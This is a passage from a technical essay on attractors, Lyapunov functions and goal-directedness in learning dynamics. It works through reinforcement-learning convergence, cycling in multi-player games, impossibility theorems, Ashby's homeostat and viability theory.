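v₁′ = γv₂ − v₁, v₂′ = γv₃ − v₂, v₃′ = γv₁ − v₃

In gradient flow on any function, v₁ and v₂ would affect each other's rates of change equally, because both effects would come from the same second derivative. Here v₂ affects the rate of change of v₁, but v₁ doesn't affect that of v₂, so the process can't be gradient flow. The differences between the estimates spiral as they shrink.

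Even so, the sum v₁² + v₂² + v₃² always falls until the estimates are zero. It changes at the rate −2(v₁² + v₂² + v₃²) + 2γ(v₁v₂ + v₂v₃ + v₃v₁), which is negative because γ < 1 and the sum of products is never larger than the sum of squares. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove convergence for all linear learners, which estimate values as weighted sums of fixed features, provided that they learn on-policy, updating each situation as often as it occurs under the policy (the rule for choosing actions) whose values they are estimating. A situation and its successor then have the same long-run distribution, so replacing every estimate with the expected estimate one step later can't increase the mean square, and discounting reduces it. The squared distance between the weights and their fixed point therefore falls under the averaged update.

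*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) relates linear TD learning to the gradient of a suitable function, so convergence proofs for gradient descent apply almost word for word. The motion in the ring can be split into a gradient part and a rotation that leaves the distance from the fixed point unchanged, much as Zhu and colleagues split the motion of a system with a limit cycle.

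A process with a Lyapunov function may still increase the error that people care about. Suppose that two situations alternate, leaving the first earns a reward of 1, leaving the second earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The correct values are 4/3 and 2/3. A learner with a single weight θ estimates them as θ and 2θ. The mean squared error of these estimates is lowest at θ = 8/15, where it is 0.4. Averaged TD learning changes θ at the rate θ′ = (1 − 3θ)/2, so a learner that starts at 8/15 moves towards 1/3, and its error rises towards 0.5. The squared distance from 1/3 falls steadily during this process and is a Lyapunov function for it.

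An observer could calculate this fixed point from the rewards and transitions without running the learner, so the claim that the distance falls can be tested. But the function measures distance from wherever the learner will end up, so it gives no independent reason to regard that point as a goal, whereas a prediction error would.

The proof requires on-policy learning. In 1995, Leemon Baird published a counterexample in which the estimates grow without limit, even though the correct values are all zero and the learner can represent them exactly. One common version has seven situations and no rewards. The policy always leads to the seventh situation, but the learner updates all seven equally often. With weights w₁ to w₈, its estimates are 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six situations and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh.

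Suppose the first six estimates are 3, the seventh is 12 and γ = 0.99, so every target is 11.88. Six of the seven updates then raise w₈ considerably, which also raises the seventh estimate. The remaining update lowers the seventh estimate only slightly, toward 11.88. The seventh estimate therefore rises overall, which raises every target. If the learner followed the policy instead, it would soon update only the seventh estimate, which would shrink. In the counterexample, zero weights are still a fixed point, but they have no Lyapunov function because almost every nearby start leads away from them.

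Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also construct an example in which TD learning with a nonlinear estimator diverges. They acknowledge that the example is somewhat contrived, and present it as a warning against assuming convergence rather than a reason to avoid all nonlinear estimators.

### Policies that oscillate

A learner that acts on its estimates affects its own training data. When it changes its policy, it meets different situations, and these can change the estimates enough to make it change its policy again.

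*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) gives a small example. A learner chooses between a left and a right branch, but the first situation on each branch has to share its value estimate with a later situation on the other branch. After fitting its estimates to the left branch, the learner estimates that left is worth 0 and right 1, so it switches to the right. After fitting them to the right branch, it estimates that left is worth 3 and right 2, so it switches back.

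This cycle is an attractor, since a learner that starts with any mixture of the two policies soon joins it. However, the cycle includes both the policy that always chooses one branch and the policy that always chooses the other, so we can predict almost nothing about what the learner will do from knowing that it is directed at the cycle. In another of the paper's examples, the learner does converge to a single policy, but it is the worse one.

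The literature describes such oscillation by dividing the space of weights into regions, each containing the weights that lead to one policy. Suppose the learner has one weight, x. When x is positive, its policy produces data that pull x toward −1, and when x is negative, the data pull x toward 1. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, x ends up alternating between about 0.053 and −0.053. If the steps gradually shrink, x can converge to 0 while the policy keeps switching, so whether the learner converges depends on whether one describes it by its weights or by its policy. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this combination of converging weights and a switching policy "chattering".

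*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) uses the word more broadly, for weights that oscillate within a bounded region, which can happen even when the steps shrink. SARSA is a form of TD learning that estimates the values of actions. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that linear SARSA can do no worse than such oscillation if the policy changes only between episodes and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Under a fixed policy, the squared distance from the weights to that policy's fixed point falls on average, and the weights converge to that point. Changing the policy can change the fixed point, but there are finitely many policies and so finitely many fixed points. In the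 example with one weight, the fixed points are −1 and 1. An update may move x either way between them, but a small step from anywhere outside the interval moves x toward it. With more weights, Gordon uses a ball large enough that updates from outside it reduce the distance to it on average under every policy.

The squared distance from this ball works like a Lyapunov function outside the ball, but it is zero everywhere inside, so it gives no information about the motion there. Gordon concedes that, because the ball is so large, the result gives little reason to expect useful estimates.

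Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche let the policy change at every step, while preventing the weights from leaving a large ball. They show that the weights approach a much smaller region if the rewards are not too large, and how fast they do so. They also explain why it is hard to guarantee convergence to a point. A policy that always favours the action with the highest estimate can change abruptly, so there may be no fixed point. At least one exists if the policy varies smoothly with the estimates, but the existing proofs of convergence to it require the policy to respond so weakly to the estimates that its choices are nearly random.

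Q-learning, which bases its target on the best next action rather than the one taken, can diverge when a fixed policy supplies the data. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that it approaches a bounded set at a known rate when the data come from a suitable policy that adapts to the current estimates. Research from 2026 still treats oscillation as a problem. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) models a related method as a system that switches between linear rules whenever the preferred policy changes. The control engineering paper *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) notes that improving a policy before fully evaluating it can make successive policies oscillate.

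### Targets that move from outside

A target can also move independently of the learner, as when a shop's customers change their habits with the seasons. Suppose the best value of a parameter θ at time t is c(t) and the loss is (θ − c(t))²/2. Gradient flow then gives θ′ = c(t) − θ.

If c(t) = sin(0.1t), every run approaches the same path, which lags the target by about one unit of time and stays within about 0.1 of it. The loss rises and falls along this path, so it isn't a Lyapunov function. But the gap between any two runs shrinks by a factor of e every unit of time, so a disturbed run returns to the path with its original timing. In an attracting cycle without an outside target, a shift in timing would persist.

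Mathematicians use pullback attractors to describe such behaviour when the rule changes with time. They fix the present moment and imagine starting the run earlier and earlier, rather than asking where it will go in the distant future. If the present state approaches the same set however the run began, that set is the pullback attractor at that moment. In the seasonal example, the set is a single point that moves over time.

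Pullback attraction alone doesn't guarantee that a process will recover from disturbances. Under the rule x′ = 2tx, a run that starts at x = 1 at time −5 shrinks to about 10⁻¹¹ by time 0, and runs that start earlier shrink even more. Zero is therefore the pullback attractor. After time 0, however, x grows away from zero, and by time 6 the same run has reached about 60,000. Proof of persistence would also require showing that runs converge in the future.

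A learner's runs can converge reliably without tracking the target. If the target in the first example moves a hundred times faster, as sin(10t), all runs still converge to one path, but that path stays within about 0.1 of zero while the target swings between −1 and 1. If the learner instead followed θ′ = −c(t) − θ, all runs would converge to a path that moves in roughly the opposite direction to a slow target. Convergence on a moving goal therefore requires both that runs from different starting points approach the same path and that this path stays close to the goal.

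A learner can stay closer to a slow target than to a fast one. If the curvature of the loss is at least μ in every direction and its minimum moves no faster than v, gradient flow reduces the learner's distance from the minimum whenever that distance is larger than v/μ. The distance therefore ends up no larger than about v/μ, just as the pursuer trails its target by v/k. This guarantee requires a speed limit v that holds whatever the learner does. There may be no such limit if the target is another learner that responds to the first.

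## Cycling and recurrence when two learners train against each other

In the contest over xy, one player changes x to lower the product and the other changes y to raise it. The origin is the only equilibrium, a state where neither player can gain by changing only its own number. When both numbers are zero, neither player can change the product alone. Whether training reaches the origin depends on how the players use their gradients to update x and y.

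### The same game under different update rules

If both players follow their gradients in continuous time, x′ = −y and y′ = x. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so it is conserved and the pair (x, y) moves around one of a family of nested circles. As with any set of nested orbits, nothing draws the pair back to its original circle after a push, and no continuous function can keep decreasing along its path.

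In practice, players take finite steps. If both step at the same time with step size η, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. Each step follows the tangent of the current circle, so it ends outside the circle and multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + η².

In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, measures its gradient there, then returns to its starting point and uses that gradient for the real step. In this game, x becomes x − ηy − η²x and y becomes y + ηx − η²y. The terms −η²x and −η²y pull the pair toward the origin, and with each update the squared distance shrinks to 1 − η² + η⁴ times its previous value.

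If the players instead take turns, so that the second responds to the first one's new position, neither effect appears. The quantity x² − ηxy + y² stays exactly constant, and the pair moves around a nearly circular ellipse.

| Update rule | Distance from the origin after 100 steps of 0.1 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous time (10 units) | Unchanged | Circles at its starting distance |
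| Simultaneous steps | About 1.64 times the start | Spirals outward without limit |
| Alternating steps | Within about 5 per cent of the start | Stays on an ellipse that depends on the start |
| Extragradient steps | About 0.61 times the start | Converges to the origin |

The losses are the same in every row. Under extragradient steps, x² + y² is a Lyapunov function and the origin is an attractor. Under simultaneous steps, x² + y² rises at every step, and in continuous time it stays constant. Whether training meets the criterion therefore depends on the update rule as well as the losses.

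Such small differences between rules matter here because the continuous process keeps the pair at a constant distance from the equilibrium, so an effect of size η² decides the outcome. If each player's loss also includes a quadratic term, x²/2 for the first and y²/2 for the second, the continuous process shrinks the distance by a factor of e per unit of time. Simultaneous steps of 0.1 then converge too, because each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.82.

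The outcome still depends on the update rule when the steps shrink. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) describes simultaneous runs with shrinking steps as spiralling out toward a circle that depends on the starting point, and extragradient runs as spiralling in to the origin. Both can happen in the xy game, but not with the same step schedule. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, simultaneous updates multiply the distance from the origin by about 1.92 and extragradient updates reduce it to about 0.74 of its starting value, so both end up circling. With steps of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, extragradient runs reach the origin, but simultaneous runs grow without limit.

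### A conserved quantity in Matching Pennies

Circling like that in the xy game also occurs when the players' choices are limited. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the first and second players show heads. In equilibrium both are 1/2.

The replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection, also describe learning. The probability of an action grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. For the first player, heads earns 2q − 1 and the average is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the difference is 2(1 − p)(2q − 1). The same calculation for the second player has the opposite sign, which gives

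p′ = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1), q′ = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

By the chain rule, ln[p(1 − p)] changes at the rate −2(2p − 1)(2q − 1), and ln[q(1 − q)] changes at the rate 2(2p − 1)(2q − 1). These cancel, so the product

K = p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

is a conserved quantity. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium and zero wherever a player always shows the same side. If play starts at p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, K is 0.0225. Each probability then swings between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. If a disturbance raises q to 0.95 at that point, the swings widen to between 0.05 and 0.95 and never narrow again.

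### Recurrence in zero-sum games

A theorem in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) extends this result to many games and to a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far, then plays the mixture of actions that maximizes the expected total minus a penalty on extreme mixtures. One choice of penalty yields the replicator dynamics.

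The theorem applies in continuous time to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The game must have an interior equilibrium, in which both players use all their actions with positive probability. The penalties must be continuous, strictly convex and sufficiently smooth, but the players can use different ones. Under these conditions, every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, except for paths from a set of starting points with zero volume.

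The proof uses a conserved volume and a conserved quantity, both easy to see in Matching Pennies. Let u = ln[p/(1 − p)] and w = ln[q/(1 − q)], each player's log odds of showing heads. Then u′ = 2(2q − 1), which depends only on w, and w′ = −2(2p − 1), which depends only on u. Since neither coordinate affects its own rate of change, a patch of states in the (u, w) plane keeps its area as it moves. Because K is constant, the patch also stays in a bounded region. It must therefore eventually overlap one of its earlier positions, as in Franks's argument about rules that preserve a probability measure.

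In a general game, Mertikopoulos and colleagues replace K with a quantity G that compares the players' running totals with an interior equilibrium. G changes at a rate equal to the first player's payoff when only the second player uses its equilibrium strategy, minus the first player's payoff when only the first player uses its equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, both payoffs equal the value of the game, so G stays constant.

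Whether play converges or cycles depends on which actions the equilibrium uses. Suppose that each player in Matching Pennies can also forfeit by paying the other player 2. Forfeiting is always worse than playing, so no equilibrium includes it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, under a slightly stronger condition on the penalties, play in such a game converges to the actions that the equilibrium uses and then wanders among them. The players stop forfeiting, and under the replicator dynamics they stop again after a small disturbance, but their choices between heads and tails keep cycling. Under an attractor account, avoiding forfeits can count as a goal of this process, but playing heads half the time cannot. The process converges to a point only if the game's sole equilibrium gives each player a single action.

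The theorem extends to networks of players in which each connected pair plays a zero-sum game, provided that the whole game has an interior equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee exact cycles, and in larger games a path may return close to its start after a long, irregular route. In every case, each player's average shortfall against its best fixed strategy goes to zero, so that average can't distinguish recurrence from convergence.

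### Drift toward the boundary

The multiplicative weights update is the step-by-step version of the replicator dynamics. At each step, a player multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηv), where v is the action's current payoff and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

In Matching Pennies, the update adds 2η(2q − 1) to u and subtracts 2η(2p − 1) from w. This step is tangent to a curve of constant K in the (u, w) plane. These curves bulge outward like the circles in the xy game, so the step always ends on a curve with a lower K. From p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, one step with η = 0.1 raises p to about 0.54 and lowers K from 0.0225 to about 0.0224. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.64 every 100 steps, as in the xy game.

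*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves the outward drift for zero-sum games with interior equilibria. It measures distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and proves a lower bound on how fast this divergence grows. In Matching Pennies, the divergence is −½ ln(16K), so it rises exactly when K falls. Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* proves that play converges to the boundary for every constant step size, in the class of games where the replicator dynamics are recurrent. Smaller steps therefore delay the drift but do not prevent it.

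Adding randomness doesn't generally help. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that play under a randomised version of the update still moves to the boundary in networks of zero-sum games, if there is an interior equilibrium whose probabilities are all rational. Play need not settle there, and *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes play that keeps fluctuating irregularly near the boundary.

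Because of this drift, the Lyapunov criterion would classify the process as pursuing predictable play, even though each player keeps shifting probability toward whichever action currently earns more. Under the multiplicative weights update, K falls at every state inside the square except the equilibrium, so K is a Lyapunov function, and the attractor is the boundary of the square, where K is zero. On the boundary, at least one player always shows the same side, and an opponent who noticed could win every round.

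### Rules whose latest state converges

Last-iterate convergence means that the current state approaches an equilibrium, rather than only the average of past states. Extragradient steps achieve it in the xy game, but they require two gradients per step. Optimistic methods avoid the second gradient by using the previous one to predict how the current one will change. They follow twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the xy game with η = 0.1, this also multiplies the distance from the origin by about 0.61 in 100 steps. The first step increases the distance slightly if the players have no previous gradient and use the current one in its place. The previous gradient is part of the state here, so the distance from the origin alone is not a Lyapunov function.

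*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) extends such results from unconstrained problems to constrained ones, including games in which the players choose probabilities. It uses an optimistic version of multiplicative weights. The ordinary version drifts away from the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, but the optimistic version adds a correction based on the previous payoffs, which brings play back to it.

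Recent work applies the same method to training language models on human preferences. People's combined preferences between answers can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, so no scoring of the answers fits them all. One response is to treat training as a zero-sum game between two ways of answering and look for its equilibrium. Many algorithms for this game add a penalty that makes convergence easier but shifts the point they converge to. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence for optimistic multiplicative weights without such a penalty. The rate is linear, meaning the error eventually shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step.

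These results show that a process with opposed losses need not cycle, but they depend on structure that many contests between neural networks lack. In the problems that Daskalakis and Panageas study, each player's loss is convex in that player's own variables, so any local minimum in those variables is also a global minimum.

### Attractors that contain no solution

Outside such well-behaved games, a method can converge reliably to a set that contains no equilibrium. Hsieh and colleagues change the xy game slightly, so that one player lowers and the other raises

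xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

where ε is a small positive number. In continuous time, x′ = −y and y′ = x + ε(y − y³). The origin is still the only critical point, the only state at which both gradients are zero. The squared distance from it changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Over a full turn at radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the two effects balance when r² = 4/3. Closer in, the pair drifts outward, and farther out it drifts inward. The process therefore has an attracting cycle close to the circle of radius 1.15.

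Hsieh and colleagues prove that this cycle also traps simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates. Their general theorem covers methods whose steps shrink at a suitable rate and whose errors are small enough on average. Such a method follows the continuous process more closely as its steps shrink. If a run starts near an attractor of that process and its steps are small enough, it converges to the attractor with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

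Near the origin, constant extragradient steps of size η pull inward at a rate proportional to η, while the added term pushes outward at a rate proportional to ε. With ε = 0.01, steps of 0.1 therefore still converge to the origin from nearby, but steps of 0.005 move away from it toward the cycle. So once the continuous process has an attractor, the verdict depends less on the update rule, but only if the steps are small compared with the forces that create the attractor.

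Under the attractor criterion, the cycle would be the pair's goal. It satisfies the requirements for plasticity and persistence, since runs approach it from inside and outside and return to it after small disturbances. Yet neither player's loss defines the cycle as a target. At every point on it, at least one player could improve its loss by changing only its own number. The cycle's size doesn't match either player's objective either. The second player's added term is highest at y = 1 and y = −1, but y swings past both values on every turn. The radius is the distance at which inward and outward pushes cancel over a full turn.

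A game can also have a good solution that training rarely reaches. In another of the examples, an unstable cycle surrounds a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4) and repels runs that approach from outside. Those runs end up on a second, attracting cycle farther out. The solution and the outer cycle are both attractors, so both count as possible goals under the criterion, and a run's starting point determines which one it reaches.

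Hsieh and colleagues caution that researchers don't know whether such cycles occur in large-scale training, such as training an image generator against a detector. Their examples show that convergence to an attractor doesn't imply that either player has succeeded by its own standard, or even that both gradients vanish there.

### What the impossibility results rule out

In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) proves that no "reasonable" algorithm can avoid these failures in every game. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it meets two modest conditions. It must stop only at critical points, and with suitable settings it must almost never converge to a strict maximum, which is a critical point from which a small move in any direction by either player would lower that player's own loss.

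Letcher's theorem states that there is a two-player game in which both losses are smooth and grow without limit as the parameters do, and in which the only critical point is a strict maximum. In this game, any algorithm must let both losses grow without limit, converge to the strict maximum, converge to a point that isn't critical, or stay in a bounded region without converging. A reasonable algorithm can do only the first or the last. In 1,000 simulated runs, all the existing methods that Letcher tested stayed in a bounded region without converging.

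A simpler zero-sum game from the same paper shows how this happens. The first player lowers, and the second raises,

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

In continuous time, x′ = x − y − x³ and y′ = x + y − y³. Half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴, which is positive at distances between 0 and 1 and negative beyond √2. Unless it starts at the origin, the pair therefore ends up in the ring between distances 1 and √2, where it keeps circling because the ring contains no critical point. Letcher proves that simultaneous, alternating, extragradient, optimistic and several more elaborate methods almost always stay bounded without converging in this game, if their steps are small enough.

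This can't happen with a single loss, because a continuous loss that grows without limit in every direction always has a lowest point. Two such losses may have no acceptable point in common. Adding a strict minimum to the game doesn't solve the problem. Letcher constructs games whose only critical point is a strict minimum, with a basin so small that a randomly started run has almost no chance of reaching it. The theorem doesn't show that the games used in machine learning behave this way, which Letcher leaves open. It also doesn't rule out algorithms that converge in every game of some narrower class.

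Another impossibility theorem concerns Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* proves that for one game, with two players and three actions each, no continuous, deterministic rule without memory has exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent set. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, which cannot attract every state because the loop has a hole and the space of strategies does not. For example, the attracting cycle in a disc draws in every state except the centre.

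The theorem relies on this game having equilibria that are not isolated points. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated, and for those games the paper gives a rule that works, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight toward it from every starting point. The impossibility also holds for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, and there it affects a set of games with positive volume. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, numerical calculations indicate that it holds for ε up to about 0.09. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use randomness or memory.

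The theorem also doesn't show that players must fail to reach an equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium reaches some equilibrium from every starting point, even in the game with the loop. If the rule also stops at every other equilibrium, small jumps can carry the state off the loop. The rule then takes it to the chosen equilibrium, and further jumps can return it along the loop. So states off the loop are also chain recurrent, which is all the theorem requires.

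The distance from the chosen equilibrium is a Lyapunov function for this rule, but calculating it requires already knowing the equilibrium, so it offers no independent test, just like a function computed from a process's future path. Biggar and colleagues show that this difficulty is probably unavoidable. Suppose every game had a rule that led to an equilibrium, along with a matching Lyapunov function, and a computer could quickly calculate both at any state. Finding an equilibrium would then reduce to a local search, in which each step improves a known score. This would make two classes of computational problems, PPAD and CLS, equal, although researchers widely believe that they differ.

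Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even the rule alone can't be calculated quickly for every game, unless another widely expected difference between complexity classes fails to hold. They also show that one common style of proof is unlikely to establish this. The conjecture doesn't affect two-player zero-sum games, whose equilibria are easy to compute.

### Two falling losses and one joint process

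Each player in these contests passes the Lyapunov test if its opponent is held fixed. In the xy game, the first player's loss is xy, which falls at the rate y² when y is fixed. The second player's loss is −xy, which falls at the rate x² when x is fixed. When both players move, xy changes at the rate x² − y², because the second player's moves raise the first player's loss while the first player's own moves lower it. On the circle of radius 1, xy oscillates between −1/2 and 1/2 twice per turn.

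In a zero-sum game, the sum of the two losses can't serve as a Lyapunov function for the pair, because it is always zero. Letcher proves a more general result. Letcher defines a measure of progress as a continuous function that is bounded below, never rises as the algorithm runs, and stays level only where the algorithm has stopped. In both of Letcher's games, no reasonable algorithm whose runs stay bounded has such a measure. Attracting cycles can still have Lyapunov functions, because those functions stay level on the cycle, where the algorithm is still moving.

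The players can sometimes be accurately described as still pursuing goals, each with a moving target. Suppose that in Letcher's zero-sum game the first player learns a hundred times faster than the second. Because y changes slowly, x stays close to a minimum of the first player's loss, starting near x = 1 when y is near zero. While x is near this minimum, the second player raises y. When y reaches about 0.38, the minimum disappears, and x drops quickly to another one near −1.15. The second player then lowers y until x has to jump back.

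For nearly the whole of each cycle, the first player is at a minimum of its loss against the current opponent, and it returns there after a small disturbance. By the attractor account's standards, it is tracking its target well. Yet the pair never settles, and the first player's target alone doesn't determine the pair's motion, because that player's success makes the target move. Whether the pair has a goal is therefore a separate question from whether its members do. It depends on whether the joint process has an attractor, and in the continuous xy game it has none.

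## Staying within a set as a weaker criterion

In the continuous xy game, the players never converge, but they stay on the circle where they start. This suggests a weaker criterion, under which a goal is a region to stay in, whatever the process does inside it. Some biological goals look like this. Principia Cybernetica Web allows a goal to be a set of acceptable states, such as body temperatures between roughly 35 and 40 degrees Celsius.

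### Ashby's essential variables

In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) bases a theory of adaptive behaviour on such regions. He singles out an animal's essential variables, the closely linked quantities on which its survival depends. A man's systolic blood pressure is one of them, since a fall from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury will quickly kill him, whereas cutting his hair from 4 inches to 1 is trivial. An animal survives as long as every essential variable stays within its limits, and Ashby calls behaviour adaptive if it keeps them there.

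The concentration of glucose in the blood, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, but it can vary within those limits without harm. If it falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. If it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver removes glucose from the blood.

Ashby similarly calls a path stable if it never leaves a chosen region of the state space. A thermostat that settles into a small, regular oscillation within that region therefore counts as stable.

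This definition is broader than Ashby's examples, most of which return to some state after a disturbance. He says a sphere on a flat table is in neutral rather than stable equilibrium. But if friction holds the sphere wherever someone puts it, the sphere never leaves any region that contains it, so its path is stable by his definition.

### Why invariance is not enough

A region that no path leaves is an invariant set, and invariant sets are too common to serve as goals. On the nested orbits, where r′ = 0, every circle is invariant, and so is every band of circles. A point at r = 1 stays on its circle, in the band from 0.9 to 1.1, in the disc r ≤ 2 and in countless other sets, and the motion gives no basis for choosing one of them as the goal. If a push moves the point to r = 1.2, it never returns to the circle or the band. It stays in the disc only because the push was too small to carry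 it past r = 2.

Processes that converge also have too many invariant sets. The states that any process will pass through from now on form an invariant set, because each state leads only to later states in the set. Even a marble rolling off a table stays within the set of states that make up its fall.

The criterion becomes informative if the region must also attract. Suppose a point circles the origin at distance r, with r′ = 0 for r ≤ 1 and r′ = 1 − r for r > 1. The process never corrects a push from r = 0.3 to r = 0.6, but after a push to r = 1.2, the excess of 0.2 shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time. The disc r ≤ 1 is therefore an attractor, although no smaller set inside it attracts anything. The function that is zero in the disc and (r − 1)² outside it falls as the point approaches the disc, just as the squared distance from Gordon's region falls on average outside that region.

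Organisms cannot come back from beyond a lethal limit, so correction has to begin inside it. For example, adrenaline flows when blood glucose falls to 0.07 per cent, before it reaches the dangerous level of 0.06 per cent. Correction near a boundary is therefore attraction to a smaller region within it. A ball that bounces between two walls without losing speed is another case of nested orbits, because a push that changes its speed has a permanent effect, even though each wall may seem to correct its course.

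This version of the criterion distinguishes between training processes that never settle. Letcher's zero-sum game meets it because the ring in which the two players' parameters circle attracts them from both inside and outside, but the continuous xy game does not, because no disc attracts the parameters. Training at the edge of stability corrects the sharpness only when it rises above the boundary at 2/η.

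An attracting region can still be too large to predict much, as Gordon's is.

### The homeostat

Ashby's homeostat is a machine that makes corrections only when it reaches a boundary. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet, and the machine's main variables are the magnets' angles from their central positions. A wire on each magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. An electronic valve converts this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation.

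Each unit sends its current through coils that turn its own magnet and the other three. That makes 16 connections, each with one control for the current's direction and another for its strength, or 32 controls in all. Depending on the settings, the magnets either come to rest at the centre and return there after a push, or swing away from it at increasing speed.

Ashby then used four stepping switches, one for each unit, to determine some of these settings. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together offer 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes, and that unit's switch keeps stepping while the magnet remains too far out.

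Ashby calls this kind of system ultrastable. If a magnet reaches the limit under the present settings, a setting changes, and the magnets continue moving from where they are. If the new setting also takes a magnet to the limit, the switch selects another, and the changes stop only when a combination of settings keeps all the magnets within the limits.

In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection while the machine was running. The magnet swung to the limit, the switch moved once, and its new position happened to bring the magnet back to the centre. After he reversed the connection again, three switch positions failed before a fourth succeeded. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then reached settings that kept it stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre,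 it became unstable again.

These disturbances change the machine's rule as well as its state, and an ordinary attractor may not persist when the rule changes. Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to an aeroplane's controls the wrong way round. The pilot would keep making every roll worse, whereas a homeostat in its place would do so only until the roll reached the limit.

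The homeostat restores the position of its magnets but not of its switches, much as the patterns in Lenia regain their shape but not their heading. Its switches also do not respond to motion inside the limit. If a setting made a magnet swing forever to 20 degrees on either side, with no tendency to regain that swing after a push, the switches would not change the setting.

Like Butterfield's individuals, the homeostat finds a solution by trial, and a failed setting does not bring the next one closer to success. If a quarter of the settings worked and the trials were independent, the chance of 17 failures in a row would be below 1 per cent. An organism might not survive that many failures, so Ashby requires the states that trigger a change of setting to lie inside the lethal limits.

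His biological example is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the zoologist Herbert Jennings exposed to a cloud of carmine grains. The animal first bent aside, then briefly reversed the current of water that carried the grains, then contracted into its tube. When the grains kept coming, it broke loose and swam away.

Some biologists would reserve the word "regulation" for systems with something like the homeostat's switches. *Regulation in ecological systems* (Leite, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) discusses a definition by Bich and colleagues that requires a specialised subsystem to change how the rest of the system works when a disturbance threatens the system's organisation. If the network as a whole absorbs the disturbance instead, the system has only dynamic stability. Leite and colleagues found no study that proposed such a subsystem in an ecosystem. On present evidence, requiring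 one would therefore exclude ecosystems even if they recover reliably, whereas the attractor account depends only on whether a system recovers, not on how.

Ashby also claimed that all isolated systems whose present state determines their future go toward equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* objects that some chaotic systems that conserve energy wander over almost their entire state space. The homeostat's success therefore depends on its switches and the availability of suitable settings, not on a general law of dynamics.

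### States from which staying is possible

Ashby's limits are the origin of viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed for processes that can be controlled. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives* (2021) gives the basic definitions. A set is viable if, from each state in it, some choice of control keeps the process inside, and invariant if every choice does. The viability kernel of a region is the largest viable set in it.

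Suppose a cart must stay between −1 and 1 on a track, and its motor can accelerate or brake it at a rate of up to 1. A cart moving right at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. At position 0.5, it has 0.5 left before the boundary. If its speed is 0.8, it needs 0.32 to stop, so its state is in the kernel. If its speed is 1.2, it needs 0.72, so its state is outside the kernel because no control can keep the cart within bounds, even though it is still within them now.

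*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies this theory to a lake and a neighbouring farm. It explains that the choice of control matters at the edge of the kernel, but any control will do for the moment in the interior. The cart at speed 0.8 can coast for another 0.18 before it has to brake, so its driver can do anything in the meantime.

The kernel describes what a controller could achieve, so it is the same whether the cart's driver is awake or asleep. It can show that a goal is attainable, but finding out whether the process pursues that goal requires holding the driver's actual way of responding fixed and disturbing the cart.

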